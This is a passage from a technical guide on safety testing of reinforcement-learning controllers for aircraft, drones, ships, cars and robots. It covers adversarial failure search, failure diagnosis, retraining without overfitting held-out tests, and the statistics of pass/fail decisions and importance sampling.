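| Two aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Five aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed and up to five aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The first three rows are averages over 200 episodes, and the others show the worst case each search found. With five hostile aircraft, random flying caused almost as many failures as the trained adversary, so training mattered most when the adversary had few aircraft. The hierarchical search repeatedly got stuck on settings that small changes could not make worse, so it may have missed worse ones. Guo and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for bringing aircraft close together, with no likelihood term, so their searches show that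 failures exist but do not look for the most likely ones.

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) looked for a variety of failures in policies for two navigation tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and for insulin dosing over a simulated day. They reduced each policy's recorded behaviour to a small graph and ran a model checker on it. They then searched from the states with the highest estimated risk, pushing the system towards states that the records covered poorly.

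Within a budget of 100 runs per task, the new search flagged 94 and 86 violations in the two navigation tasks, while model checking found between 5 and 11 in each of the three tasks. In insulin dosing, DRLFuzz, a rival method, found the most violations (100), but they were less varied than those from the new search, with an average distance between pairs of failing runs of 35 compared with 72. In the navigation tasks, DRLFuzz produced the more varied failures.

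These counts need checking because the published algorithm records a violation when a trained network estimates that the risk is too high, even if no harm follows in the simulator. The search also alters the system's state directly, so it can create a combination of glucose level and recent doses that no patient could reach. Testers should replay each flagged run from a realistic starting point and count only the runs that break the requirement.

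### Sorting failures into types

A search can produce hundreds of failures with the same cause. An adversary is especially likely to do this, because it can keep getting the same reward by repeating a failure it has already found. Engineers need to know how many distinct problems there are, so testers have to group the failed runs by cause.

Failures can be sorted into types by describing each one with a few features and treating each combination of features as a type. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* did this for a mobile robot that shares a factory floor with people. It sorted collisions into nine types, using features such as direction, speed and whether the robot's laser scanner had triggered. An adversary rewarded for the single most dangerous moment of each run caused more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons. It had a smaller advantage in the number of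 collision types, finding more than random sampling in four of the test settings and fewer in one.

Features describe what a failure looks like but may not reveal its cause. Lee and colleagues read the ACAS X encounters and grouped them by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the instruction to climb brought them closer together. In others, a pilot briefly flew against an instruction or one aircraft turned unusually fast. Most near collisions had more than one cause. Testers can find out which disturbances matter by replaying a failure and removing them one at a time. If the aircraft still nearly collide without the fast turn, the turn doesn't belong in the description of that type of failure.

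Grouping also revealed a design fault in the three-aircraft encounters. This fault deserves more attention than a dozen similar cases of a reckless pilot. Aircraft with ACAS X coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and kept approaching one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the fault and were working on it.

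### Faults of the policy and hopeless situations

Some failures cannot be prevented by any controller, and retraining the policy on them would waste effort. The robot study excluded in advance collisions in which a person walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving robot from behind. Such rules are easy to apply but can hide real faults. For example, the second rule would exclude a collision caused by a robot cutting in front of someone and braking hard.

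Simple physics can sometimes show whether the policy could have avoided a collision. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead on a road with no room to swerve. The car needs 14 metres to stop, so a collision is inevitable. At 12 m/s it would have needed only 9 metres. If parked vans were hiding the pavement, the policy was at fault for driving too fast several seconds earlier. Testers should therefore look for the last moment when a different action would have prevented the failure, and check whether the policy had enough information to choose that action.

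Testers can also run another controller in the same situation. If it avoids the failure, the failure was avoidable. The comparison of ACAS X with TCAS does this on a large scale. Both simulations use the same random seeds, but once the two systems give different instructions, the same seeds can produce different manoeuvres, so TCAS may have survived some encounters because it faced easier ones. Testers can rule this out by replaying the recorded manoeuvres exactly, although real pilots might have reacted differently to different instructions.

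If no available controller can avoid the failure, testers can search for a sequence of control actions that would have prevented it. Finding one proves only that the failure was avoidable with hindsight, while an unsuccessful search suggests, but does not prove, that the failure was unavoidable.

Whether to fix a failure sometimes depends on what else the system has to do. Lee and colleagues describe encounters in which two aircraft fly level at different altitudes until one suddenly climbs or descends towards the other just before they pass, leaving too little time to respond. ACAS X could prevent some of these near collisions by alerting earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts. Whoever sets the safety requirements has to decide whether preventing those near collisions justifies the extra alerts.

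### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the search is weak. Lee and colleagues found no near collision from 82 starting positions, and they acknowledge that either none was possible or the search missed it. In an overview of these methods, the Stanford AI Lab says more research is needed on how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

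A low failure count can be misleading, as tests on a simulated ship show. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained adversaries to steer two other ships into the path of a ship with a collision-avoidance system. They used co-simulation, which connects separately built models of parts such as the engine, rudder and autopilot without revealing how each one works. The avoidance system was simple and hand-written. It turned the ship to starboard and could respond to only one other ship at a time.

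One adversary caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead, the same adversary caused collisions in only 19. After 10 million more training steps with both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. Most of the apparent improvement came from the adversary not having trained against the new system. Retraining a policy also changes its behavior, so testers need to retrain the adversary against the new policy before they interpret a fall in failures.

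One response is to measure coverage, or how much of the range of possible disturbances the tests have tried. Corso and colleagues describe a measure based on a grid of n points with spacing δ:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{n}$$

Here d<sub>j</sub> is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. Suppose wind ranges from 0 to 20 m/s, the grid points are 5 m/s apart, and the tests are at 0, 4, 5 and 6 m/s. The distances, capped at 5 m/s, are 0, 0, 4, 5 and 5, so coverage is 1 − 14/25, or 44%. Adding a test at 15 m/s raises coverage to 64%, whereas another test at 5 m/s adds nothing. A second measure, star discrepancy, compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the range. The original four tests all fall in the lowest 30% of the range, so the discrepancy is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

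Measuring coverage helps show which conditions are untested, but a failure can occur in a region much smaller than the grid spacing. Filling a finer grid soon becomes impossible as the number of disturbances grows. Testers can measure coverage of the system's states instead, but many combinations of position and speed may be unreachable, so coverage may never approach 100%. Corso and colleagues suggest also tracking how much coverage each new test adds. If new tests add less and less, the tests may have covered everything reachable, or the search may be stuck.

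Another response is to run several different kinds of search. Sitorus and colleagues trained three kinds of adversary five times each, and on average they caused collisions in 66.8%, 65.2% and 51.8% of situations. But in one situation where the other ships were much slower than the ship under test, only the weakest kind caused a collision, by taking a wide angle and then turning sharply. Repeating a search also helps, since the five runs of the second kind had collision rates ranging from 58% to 71%.

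The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many types of failure both have missed. If one finds 12 types, the other finds 10, and 8 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together the two searches have found 14 of these. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all types are equally easy to find. Both searches tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher. Two searches that use the same simulator will also both miss any failure it can't produce. The sensors in the ACAS X tests had no noise, so no search of that simulator could have found a failure caused by noise.

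Le and colleagues prove that their combined method misses an existing violation with a probability of at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe run appears in the simplified graph or starts from a state flagged as risky, that the risk estimates are accurate everywhere, and that the method fails to recognise unfamiliar situations at a rate of at most δ. Those assumptions are about as hard to establish as the conclusion. Their experiment is a better argument than the proof for using more than one method. After they added a shield to the navigation policies, model checking found no violations, but the search still flagged 63 and 57.

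Testers can measure the strength of a search directly by planting faults. They damage copies of the system in ways they know can cause a failure, then count how many of the faults the search detects. A neural network has no rules to edit, so they can instead add a small program that, for instance, delays the drone's commands by half a second whenever a tree is on its left and the wind exceeds 8 m/s. They can also use earlier versions of the policy with known weaknesses. If the search detects 15 out of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%.

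That rate applies to real faults only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones, and people tend to plant faults they can imagine. Still, planting faults is the only one of the three responses that tests whether the search can find a failure known to exist. Coverage and overlap can both look good when every search has the same weakness. Testers should plant faults that need several disturbances in succession, keep them secret from whoever tunes the search, and repeat the exercise for each retrained policy.

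## Retraining on failures without spoiling the tests

The search gives developers a list of situations in which the policy is unsafe. They have to find the cause of each failure, choose a remedy and retrain the policy. They then have to repeat every earlier test, because retraining can change the policy's behaviour in any situation. The new version usually has new failures, so they repeat the process. With each round the developers learn more about the tests, so passing them becomes weaker evidence that the policy is safe.

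### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on the cause. The examples in this table are invented failures of the forest drone.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely met these conditions in training | Add more such cases | Gusts close to a tree |
| The dangerous behaviour earned a good reward | Change the reward or add a limit | Passing 10 cm from a tree at no penalty |
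| The policy fails nearly every hard case, so it has no successes to learn from | A curriculum that starts with easier cases | Wind that rises from 2 to 9 m/s during training |
| Each retraining removes one failure, and the search soon finds a similar one | An adversary trained alongside the policy | Gusts timed to hit the drone in mid-turn |
| No available controller copes | A narrower operating domain | A headwind faster than the drone can fly |

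In the drone study itself, adding wind to the training greatly improved success in wind, so lack of practice was probably the cause.

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the diagnosis of failures for a robot arm that handles objects on a table. An AI model that can interpret images and text labels the stage and cause of each failure from a recording. It got both right for 69 of 80 recordings, and for five more on a second attempt, though in practice nobody would know which recordings needed one. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies only the factors named in the diagnosis. After retraining, the real arm succeeded in 90% of trials under the conditions that had caused failures, compared with 77.5% when the team varied conditions broadly instead. Each percentage comes from 80 trials, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

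The mistake that causes a crash may come well before the crash. *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) retrains a simulated drone that follows written instructions. For each failed training flight, it returns the simulator to several earlier moments, tries other actions there, and lets the policy fly on from each one. Some of the actions come from the policy and others from simple rules, such as climbing over the obstacle. An action counts as a repair only if the flight gets past the original point of failure, and does so again on a second try. Training on the rule-based actions without this check made the policy worse, but those that passed it became the most useful training data. Three rounds of retraining raised success on the test routes from 46.4% to 67.5% and halved the collisions.

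A flight ends at its first failure, so it can't reveal any later ones. Suppose a route has two difficult points, and the drone crashes on half of its attempts to pass each one. Half of all flights crash at the first point and a quarter at the second. If retraining eliminates crashes at the first point, crashes at the second double to half of all flights, although the policy is no worse there. Developers therefore need to count how many flights reach each point and search for failures again after every retraining.

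Changing the reward affects behaviour in every situation, including those the policy already handled well. For example, Hao's extra safety penalty lengthened the robot arm's paths. Average rewards from before and after the change are not comparable, so developers should compare clearances and arrival rates instead.

Narrowing the operating domain requires no retraining. If the drone fails in wind above 4.5 m/s, its makers can forbid flights above that speed. Operators then lose flying days with stronger wind, and they need a reliable way to measure the wind, with a margin for gusts that arrive after take-off. The new limit also needs to be tested on new runs, because developers who set it where failures stopped in one set of runs will tend to pick a point where the policy passed by luck.

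### Learning the case instead of the fault

A policy retrained on one recorded failure may learn to handle only that failure. If a gust from the left pushed a drone into a tree three seconds into a flight, the policy may learn to lean left three seconds into every flight. To prevent this, developers can train on many variations of the failure. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes creating new failure states by altering observed ones in the simulator, which also reduces the number of runs needed to collect failures.

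Developers can check for this problem by keeping some variations out of training, such as a gust from the right at a different tree. *REPORT-OPS* (2026) sets out a similar rule for reporting software used in high-performance computing. Each round uses the target cases that prompted the change, held-out cases that show whether it works elsewhere, and regression cases that show whether it broke anything. A new version replaces the old one only if it meets preset criteria on all three.

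### Forgetting old skills

Wu and colleagues found that a policy trained only on repairs drifts in situations that needed none. Repairs often involve turning, for instance, so the policy starts to turn too much elsewhere. They counter this by mixing two kinds of training example:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{repairs}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retained}}$$

Training minimises the total error 𝓛. The first term measures how far the policy is from the repairs, and the second, weighted by λ, measures how far it is from its own earlier actions on successful flights. A larger λ preserves old skills but slows the learning of new ones. It also preserves bad habits, because a flight that passed dangerously close to a tree still counts as successful if the drone arrived.

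Other developers keep the old training data. In the robot-arm study, removing the original demonstrations from retraining reduced success under the original conditions from 75 of 80 trials (93.75%) to 68 (85%). Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, but it could also be due to chance.

Regression tests repeat the scenarios that earlier versions passed. Developers should compare the two versions scenario by scenario, because a higher total can still include new failures. A policy that improves from 90 passes out of 100 to 96 may have fixed nine scenarios and broken three. The comparison also has to allow for randomness. When Wu and colleagues tested the same policy twice, about a quarter of the routes had a different outcome, and the overall success rate moved by up to about two percentage points. If 2% of flights end in a crosswind landing, a drone that could no longer land in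 a crosswind would lose only two points. Each important skill therefore needs its own regression test, with enough runs to detect a loss.

### Curricula and adversaries

A curriculum controls the order and frequency of training cases. The method in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) feeds a drone policy false observations and makes them stronger in stages. It stops when the estimates of future reward from two successive stages nearly agree. This agreement shows that training has settled, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the policy is safe.

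In adversarial training, a second program creates the hard cases and changes them as the policy improves. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write this as a game:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_\theta, \phi')\right]$$

The adversary, with settings ψ, produces a traffic scenario φ′ that minimizes the driving policy's total reward J. Training then adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise J again.

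The adversary can win by creating crashes that no driver could avoid. The policy then gets the same large penalty however it steers or brakes, so it learns nothing about how to do either. It can reduce the penalty only by staying out of traffic, which may make it too cautious to be useful.

Mei and colleagues run each scenario with a rule-based driver that knows in advance how the other vehicles will move. They call a scenario solvable if this driver avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route. They then train the adversary to prefer solvable scenarios, which reduced the share of unsolvable ones from about 4% to 0.1%. Because the rule-based driver knows what is coming, some "solvable" scenarios may still be impossible for a policy that has to react to what it sees.

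Scenarios the policy can't solve can take up much of the training if the curriculum favours failures, even when they make up only 4% of the set. Mei and colleagues weight each scenario's chance of selection by 1 minus the policy's predicted chance of success. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts at 96 scenarios and never succeeds at the other four. The 96 have a total weight of 9.6 and the four have a total of 4, so 29% of the training goes on those four.

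The table shows how policies trained in different ways performed on 98 separate traffic scenarios.

| Training scenarios | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| Plain adversary | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Adversary that prefers solvable scenarios | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| The same, weighted towards predicted failures | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

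Preferring solvable scenarios improved each figure by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as results varied between training runs. The policy trained against the plain adversary completed more of its route than the one trained on recorded traffic, so by that measure the adversary did not make it over-cautious. All four policies crash far too often to be used on a road.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives clearer evidence of over-caution. In normal traffic, a policy trained with the same plain adversary drove 22% slower than one trained with an adjustable adversary and completed 67% of its route, compared with 77%. Driving more slowly did not make it safer, as its collision rate was 18% against 16%. Developers can detect over-caution only if they measure speed and completion as well as crashes.

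### Loops that combine training and verification

Two methods from 2026 run the whole loop automatically. *SMC-ES*, from July, trains a policy on a small set of scenarios until the policy meets every limit in all of them, then tests it on new random scenarios. If a run fails, the method adds that scenario to the training set and resumes training. The loop ends when a policy completes well over 1,000 consecutive test runs without a failure, a test designed to show with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

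A run also fails if its reward falls below a stated minimum, so a policy cannot pass by doing nothing. For a simulated walking humanoid, the verified minimum was 12,240, higher than the best average among ten other methods (11,888). For a four-legged robot, it was 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133. Of 25 ready-made policies from a public collection, 19 failed the same test when it was applied only to safety. *SMC-ES* claims that the humanoid never falls, which is too strong because the test allows for failures in up to 1% of runs.

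The August framework, from *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), also tests how large a region of starting states (such as positions, angles and speeds) the policy can handle. The region begins as an ellipsoid in which a simple controller is provably safe if a linear model of the machine is accurate. Once a neural policy passes the statistical test there, the program lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid, retrains the policy and tests it again. If no policy passes, it returns to the last verified policy and region, stops lengthening that axis and tries another. The process ends when no axes are left to try.

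The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for Cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, the difference between them is misleading, because Cartpole's state has 4 dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12. The fourth root of 6.14 and the twelfth root of 224.04 are both about 1.57, so the axes grew by an average of about 57% in each case.

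The original and enlarged regions also have different guarantees. The mathematical proof covers every state in the original region but depends on the linear model. The statistical test uses the full simulator but allows failures in 1% of runs, and those failures could be anywhere in the enlarged region. Because the original quadrotor region is only 0.45% of the enlarged one, a policy could fail throughout the original region and still pass the test. Curcio and colleagues ruled this out by testing the original region separately, and they found no failures there.

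Four policies trained with other reinforcement learning methods failed in 5% to 48% of runs in the original quadrotor region. The comparison gives the new framework an advantage, because those policies were not retrained on the failures found in testing.

The final policies also flew a real quadrotor around a cage, even with a powerful fan blowing, while the simple controller failed with the fan on. Neither policy from the first stage completed its flight in a more detailed simulator, although both had passed the statistical test for the small region. The flight may have taken them outside that region.

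Both loops require a lot of computing. Training the quadrotor policy took 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, or 32 hours with added noise. Training the humanoid in *SMC-ES* would have taken about 10,900 hours on one core, whereas other methods trained it in 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

### How repeated testing weakens a test

Suppose a policy must fail on fewer than 1% of runs, and the test is 300 runs without a failure. A policy that fails on exactly 1% of runs should not pass, and it usually won't:

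$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

Its chance of passing is 4.9%. Now suppose the developers retrain 20 times, without making the policy any better, and test each version on 300 fresh runs. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{20} \approx 0.63$$

The developers have a 63% chance of getting a clean test report for a policy that does not meet the requirement. An assessor who sees only that report cannot tell it apart from a report on a policy that passed on the first attempt.

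Reusing the 300 scenarios makes the problem worse. Suppose the 1% failure rate consists of 100 equally common kinds of failure, and the test reveals three of them. The developers fix those three and rerun the test. If retraining has broken nothing else, the policy is certain to pass, though its failure rate has fallen only to 0.97%. With 300 fresh scenarios, its chance of passing would be 5.4%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) was an early warning that developers who repeatedly use a held-out test end up fitting their work to it. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error in the measured scores for k versions and n test cases is of the order of √(log k / n) if developers choose the versions without seeing the results, but can reach √(k/n) if each result guides the next version. For 100 versions and 10,000 cases, these errors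 are roughly 2 and 10 percentage points. The error is usually smaller in practice because successive versions tend to resemble one another.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a program that classifies land by forest type in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. In each of 200 rounds, an AI model proposed up to eight changes, and the program adopted the one that scored best on a fixed set of 2,000 test cases. Over 30 repeats, it adopted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no improvement on 50,000 separate cases. The final programs were still among the best in the study because the real improvements outweighed the false ones. But a safety approval applies to one version, so a mistake about that version matters even if most changes are improvements.

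### Keeping the tests honest

A separate team can run the held-out test, as in AMLAS-RL, and tell the developers only whether the policy passed. This requires extra staff, and developers have to find the cause of a failure using their own tests. If the team hands over a failed run, that scenario becomes training material and the team has to replace it in the held-out test.

Fresh random scenarios for each release prevent developers from fitting the policy to particular cases. New test data is expensive when people have to label it, but a simulator can generate new scenarios for only the cost of computing. Twenty tests of 300 runs, at ten minutes a run, take 1,000 hours of computing. Developers still need a fixed regression set to compare versions, because one version may get an easier set of fresh scenarios than another. Fresh scenarios also don't reduce the 63% figure, which already assumes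 fresh runs.

Reducing that figure requires a stricter test as the number of attempts grows. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of a wrong pass by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts and a total of 5%, the limit is 0.25% per attempt, which raises the number of clean runs required from 300 to 597. Good policies fail the longer test more often. A policy that fails on 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of passing the 300-run test but a 55% chance of passing the 597-run test.

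If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, attempt t can receive 1/(t(t + 1)) of the 5%, and these shares never add up to more than the whole. Sun and colleagues use this division as part of their correction. Under this division, the first attempt needs 368 clean runs and the twentieth needs 900.

Corrections can also block real improvements. In the forest study, dividing the permitted error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons eliminated false improvements, but the final program improved by only 2.35 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' method allows more error early on and reveals only which change, if any, the program adopted. It also produced no false improvements, and the program improved by 7.02 points. With 10,000 test cases instead of 2,000, the two methods gave similar gains.

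Their reasoning also applies to a release test that reuses its scenarios. If developers learn only that a version failed, and stop at the first pass, every earlier version gets the same result, so developers learn nothing about individual scenarios. Correcting for the number of attempts is then enough. The correction has to count every version tested, so the test team should log them all.

*SMC-ES* applies the same 99% confidence level to every new candidate without correcting for repeated testing, but its test is long enough to largely make up for this. A policy that fails on 1% of runs has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so it would take more than 200 such candidates to raise the chance of at least one passing to 1%.

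Developers should also fix a stopping rule before testing starts, covering both the length of each test and the number of attempts. Without one, a tester could keep testing until 300 runs in a row succeeded. A policy that fails on 1% of runs would reach that streak after about 1,940 runs on average. The rule might allow five attempts, after which the developers must narrow the operating domain or reconsider the training plan. They may then have to abandon a policy that one more round of retraining would have made good enough.

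## Measuring performance and deciding pass or fail

Once retraining stops, the developers freeze the policy and a test team runs it under disturbances that occur as often as they do in operation. The team uses the recorded runs to decide whether the policy meets each requirement. That decision depends on what the team counts as a failure, how many runs it has and how sure it needs to be.

### Why average reward is the wrong measure

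Training maximises average reward, so developers always have this figure, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) trained four policies to steer a simulated robot past hazards to a goal, then ran each policy 10,000 times with slight noise in its actions. A run failed if the robot missed the goal or if its total safety cost exceeded 100.

| Training method | Average reward | Failed runs |
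|---|---|---|
| TRPO (a relative of PPO) | 27.0 | 12.1% |
| PPO | 26.5 | 10.9% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian cost limit | 21.7 | 3.1% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian cost limit | 11.1 | 8.1% |

The policy with the highest reward failed most often. Average reward is also hard to estimate precisely. For the policy that averaged 21.7, the guaranteed lower bound after 10,000 runs was −278. That bound was calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the full range of rewards a run could earn. The published figures imply a range of about 20,000 points.

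Counting failed runs avoids both problems, as long as the count includes both task failures and safety violations. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task on only 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget on 99.8%.

A count of failures doesn't measure how close the other runs came to failing, so the team should record margins too. Suppose the team flies the forest drone 2,995 times and the smallest clearance from a tree is 0.31 metres. The team can then say with 95% confidence that at most one flight in 1,000 comes closer than 0.31 metres. This follows from the sample-size formula below and needs no assumption about how the clearances vary.

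The team needs to record the severity of each failure, because a simple count treats a scraped branch and a full-speed crash alike. A drone that hits a tree at 15 m/s has 225 times the kinetic energy of one that hits it at 1 m/s. The team can sort failures into bands by impact speed and set a separate limit for each band. The threshold for counting a run as a failure can alone determine whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues trained their cost-limited policies to keep the average cost below 25, then tested them with a budget of 100 per run. For the four-legged robot under small bounded disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 3% with a budget of 100, 38% with a budget of 50 and 80% with a budget of 25.

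A single failure rate for the whole operating domain applies to only one mix of conditions. A drone that fails on 5% of flights in strong wind and never in light wind will fail once in 2,000 flights if 1% of them meet strong wind, but once in 100 if 20% do. Separate failure rates for each part of the domain let each operator calculate the rate for its own mix of conditions, and also show where to narrow the domain.

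### A stunt-driving controller tested outside its training

The choice of test conditions and pass criteria can greatly change the result. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180° and drives off forwards. The controller's developers had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from one starting condition. The new tests varied conditions that training had kept fixed. They also required the car to have almost stopped rotating and sliding when the controller hands back control, which the training objective did not require.

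In 215 of 1,152 trials (18.7%) in the driving simulator CARLA, the car turned by 180° ± 10°. In 20 of those, it was still spinning or sliding at the end, which left 195 accepted trials (16.9% of all trials).

| Condition | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Clear or cloudy | 20.1% |
| Rain | 22.6% |
| Fog | 4.9% |
| 0.5 seconds' wait before the manoeuvre | 0% |
| 2.5 to 6.5 seconds' wait | 17.0–27.1% |
| Steering starts at a reverse speed of 10 m/s | 37.5–56.2% |
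| Steering starts at 14 or 18 m/s | 0–12.5% |
| Day | 16.8% |
| Night | 17.0% |

The fall from 90% to 17% overstates how much worse the controller performs on new roads. The controller learns a schedule that includes the reverse speed at which steering starts and the heading at which the spin ends. The tests varied both, so most trials used a schedule the controller had not learned. The best of the 12 combinations passed 54 of 96 trials. No trial with the half-second wait passed, probably because the simulator had just placed the car on the road and it was still settling on its suspension. Excluding the 24 trials with that wait, the best combination passed 54 of 72, or 75%.

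The tests gave every combination equal weight regardless of how often it occurs, so the 16.9% figure is not a failure probability either. The 1,152 trials also amount to only 192 distinct conditions with six runs of each, because time of day and the length of the recording after the manoeuvre made almost no difference, as the testers had expected. The fog result has a separate problem because the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began in those trials.

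The comparison of pass criteria is more convincing. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25° and kept measuring after the controller had handed back control. It passed 156 trials, but only 80 of them met the stricter test. It also ranked one combination best, with 54.2% success, although the car completed the turn under control in none of that combination's 96 trials. The controller typically stopped at about 158°, and the car coasted the rest of the way.

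Testing one setting at a time would not have shown that ending the spin at a later heading helped at a reverse speed of 10 m/s but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6 m/s. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried an adaptive search that starts with extreme settings and then traces the edges of the safe regions. It found 181 of the 195 accepted trials in 631 runs but missed two small safe regions.

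### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a policy fails k times in n independent runs. The exact upper bound on its failure probability, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure probability is p. With δ = 0.05, any policy worse than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of failing k times or fewer. This is what "95% confidence" means here, and it does not mean that this particular policy has a 95% chance of being good enough.

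With no failures, only one term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. The number of clean runs needed to support a limit of p is therefore

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs, a test that allows no failures needs 2,995 runs. Allowing one failure raises this to about 4,740 runs, and allowing two raises it to about 6,290. The longer tests are less likely to reject a good policy. A policy that fails once in 2,000 runs fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure.

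The same formula works for failures per hour if the failure rate is constant. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure per billion hours, the figure for catastrophic failures of large aircraft, takes about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the team makes only one attempt. Repeated attempts require a stricter test. Twenty slight variations on each of 150 scenarios do not count as 3,000 independent runs, because a policy that fails in one scenario will probably fail in most of its variations too.

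### Importance sampling

Most of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x in operation, and let I(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the average of I(x) under p. Multiplying and dividing by another density, q, leaves it unchanged:

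$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The team draws disturbances from a proposal distribution q and weights each failure by p/q, where p is the distribution of disturbances in operation. If q makes a gust 1,000 times as common as it is in operation, a failure in that gust counts as a thousandth of a failure.

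Suppose gusts follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the policy fails whenever a gust exceeds 4. The true failure probability is 0.0000317. With plain simulation, the standard error as a fraction of the true value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

Getting this down to 10% takes about 3.2 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

Now suppose the team draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4. Half of the runs fail, and the weight of a gust x is

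$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{\,8-4x}$$

| Gust drawn | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Safe | 0 |
| 4.1 | Failure | 0.000225 |
| 4.5 | Failure | 0.000045 |
| 5.0 | Failure | 0.000006 |

The average of these four contributions is 0.000069, about twice the true value. The number of runs needed for a 10% error depends on how much the contributions vary. Their average square is e<sup>16</sup> times the chance that a standard normal gust exceeds 8, or 5.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. This is 5.5 times the square of the failure probability, so the variance is 4.5 times that square, and the number of runs needed is 4.5/0.1², or about 450. Sampling around the failure region reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 7,000.

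The method can underestimate the failure probability when the policy also fails somewhere the team did not expect. Suppose it also fails in gusts below −3, which have a probability of 0.00135, so the true failure probability is 0.00138. A proposal centred on 4 produces a gust below −3 about once in 800 billion draws, so the team will again get an estimate of about 0.00003, which is too low by a factor of 44. The calculated error will still be about 10%, because none of the runs sample the second region.

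The estimate is unbiased in theory because the proposal can produce every gust. But it is correct on average only because of failures that occur once in 800 billion draws and have weights of nearly 500 million or more, and no real test will include one of them.

A plain test needs relatively few runs to catch this mistake. In 3,000 runs with ordinary gusts, the chance of at least one failure is 98%. Once teams know about both regions, they can also mix proposals, for example by drawing half of the gusts around 4 and half around −3. A plain test helps less if the second region is as rare as the first. If the policy failed below −4 instead, the estimate would be half the true value and 3,000 ordinary runs would probably all be safe. Teams therefore have to search for failures before using importance sampling, because the estimate can leave out any failure region the search missed.

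### Learning where to sample

Later methods combine the search with the estimate. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use the statistical model from Bayesian optimisation to predict how likely the system is to fail at any setting of the disturbances. Each round adds three simulated runs, chosen for different purposes:

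- One explores settings where the prediction is most uncertain.
- One refines the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe settings.
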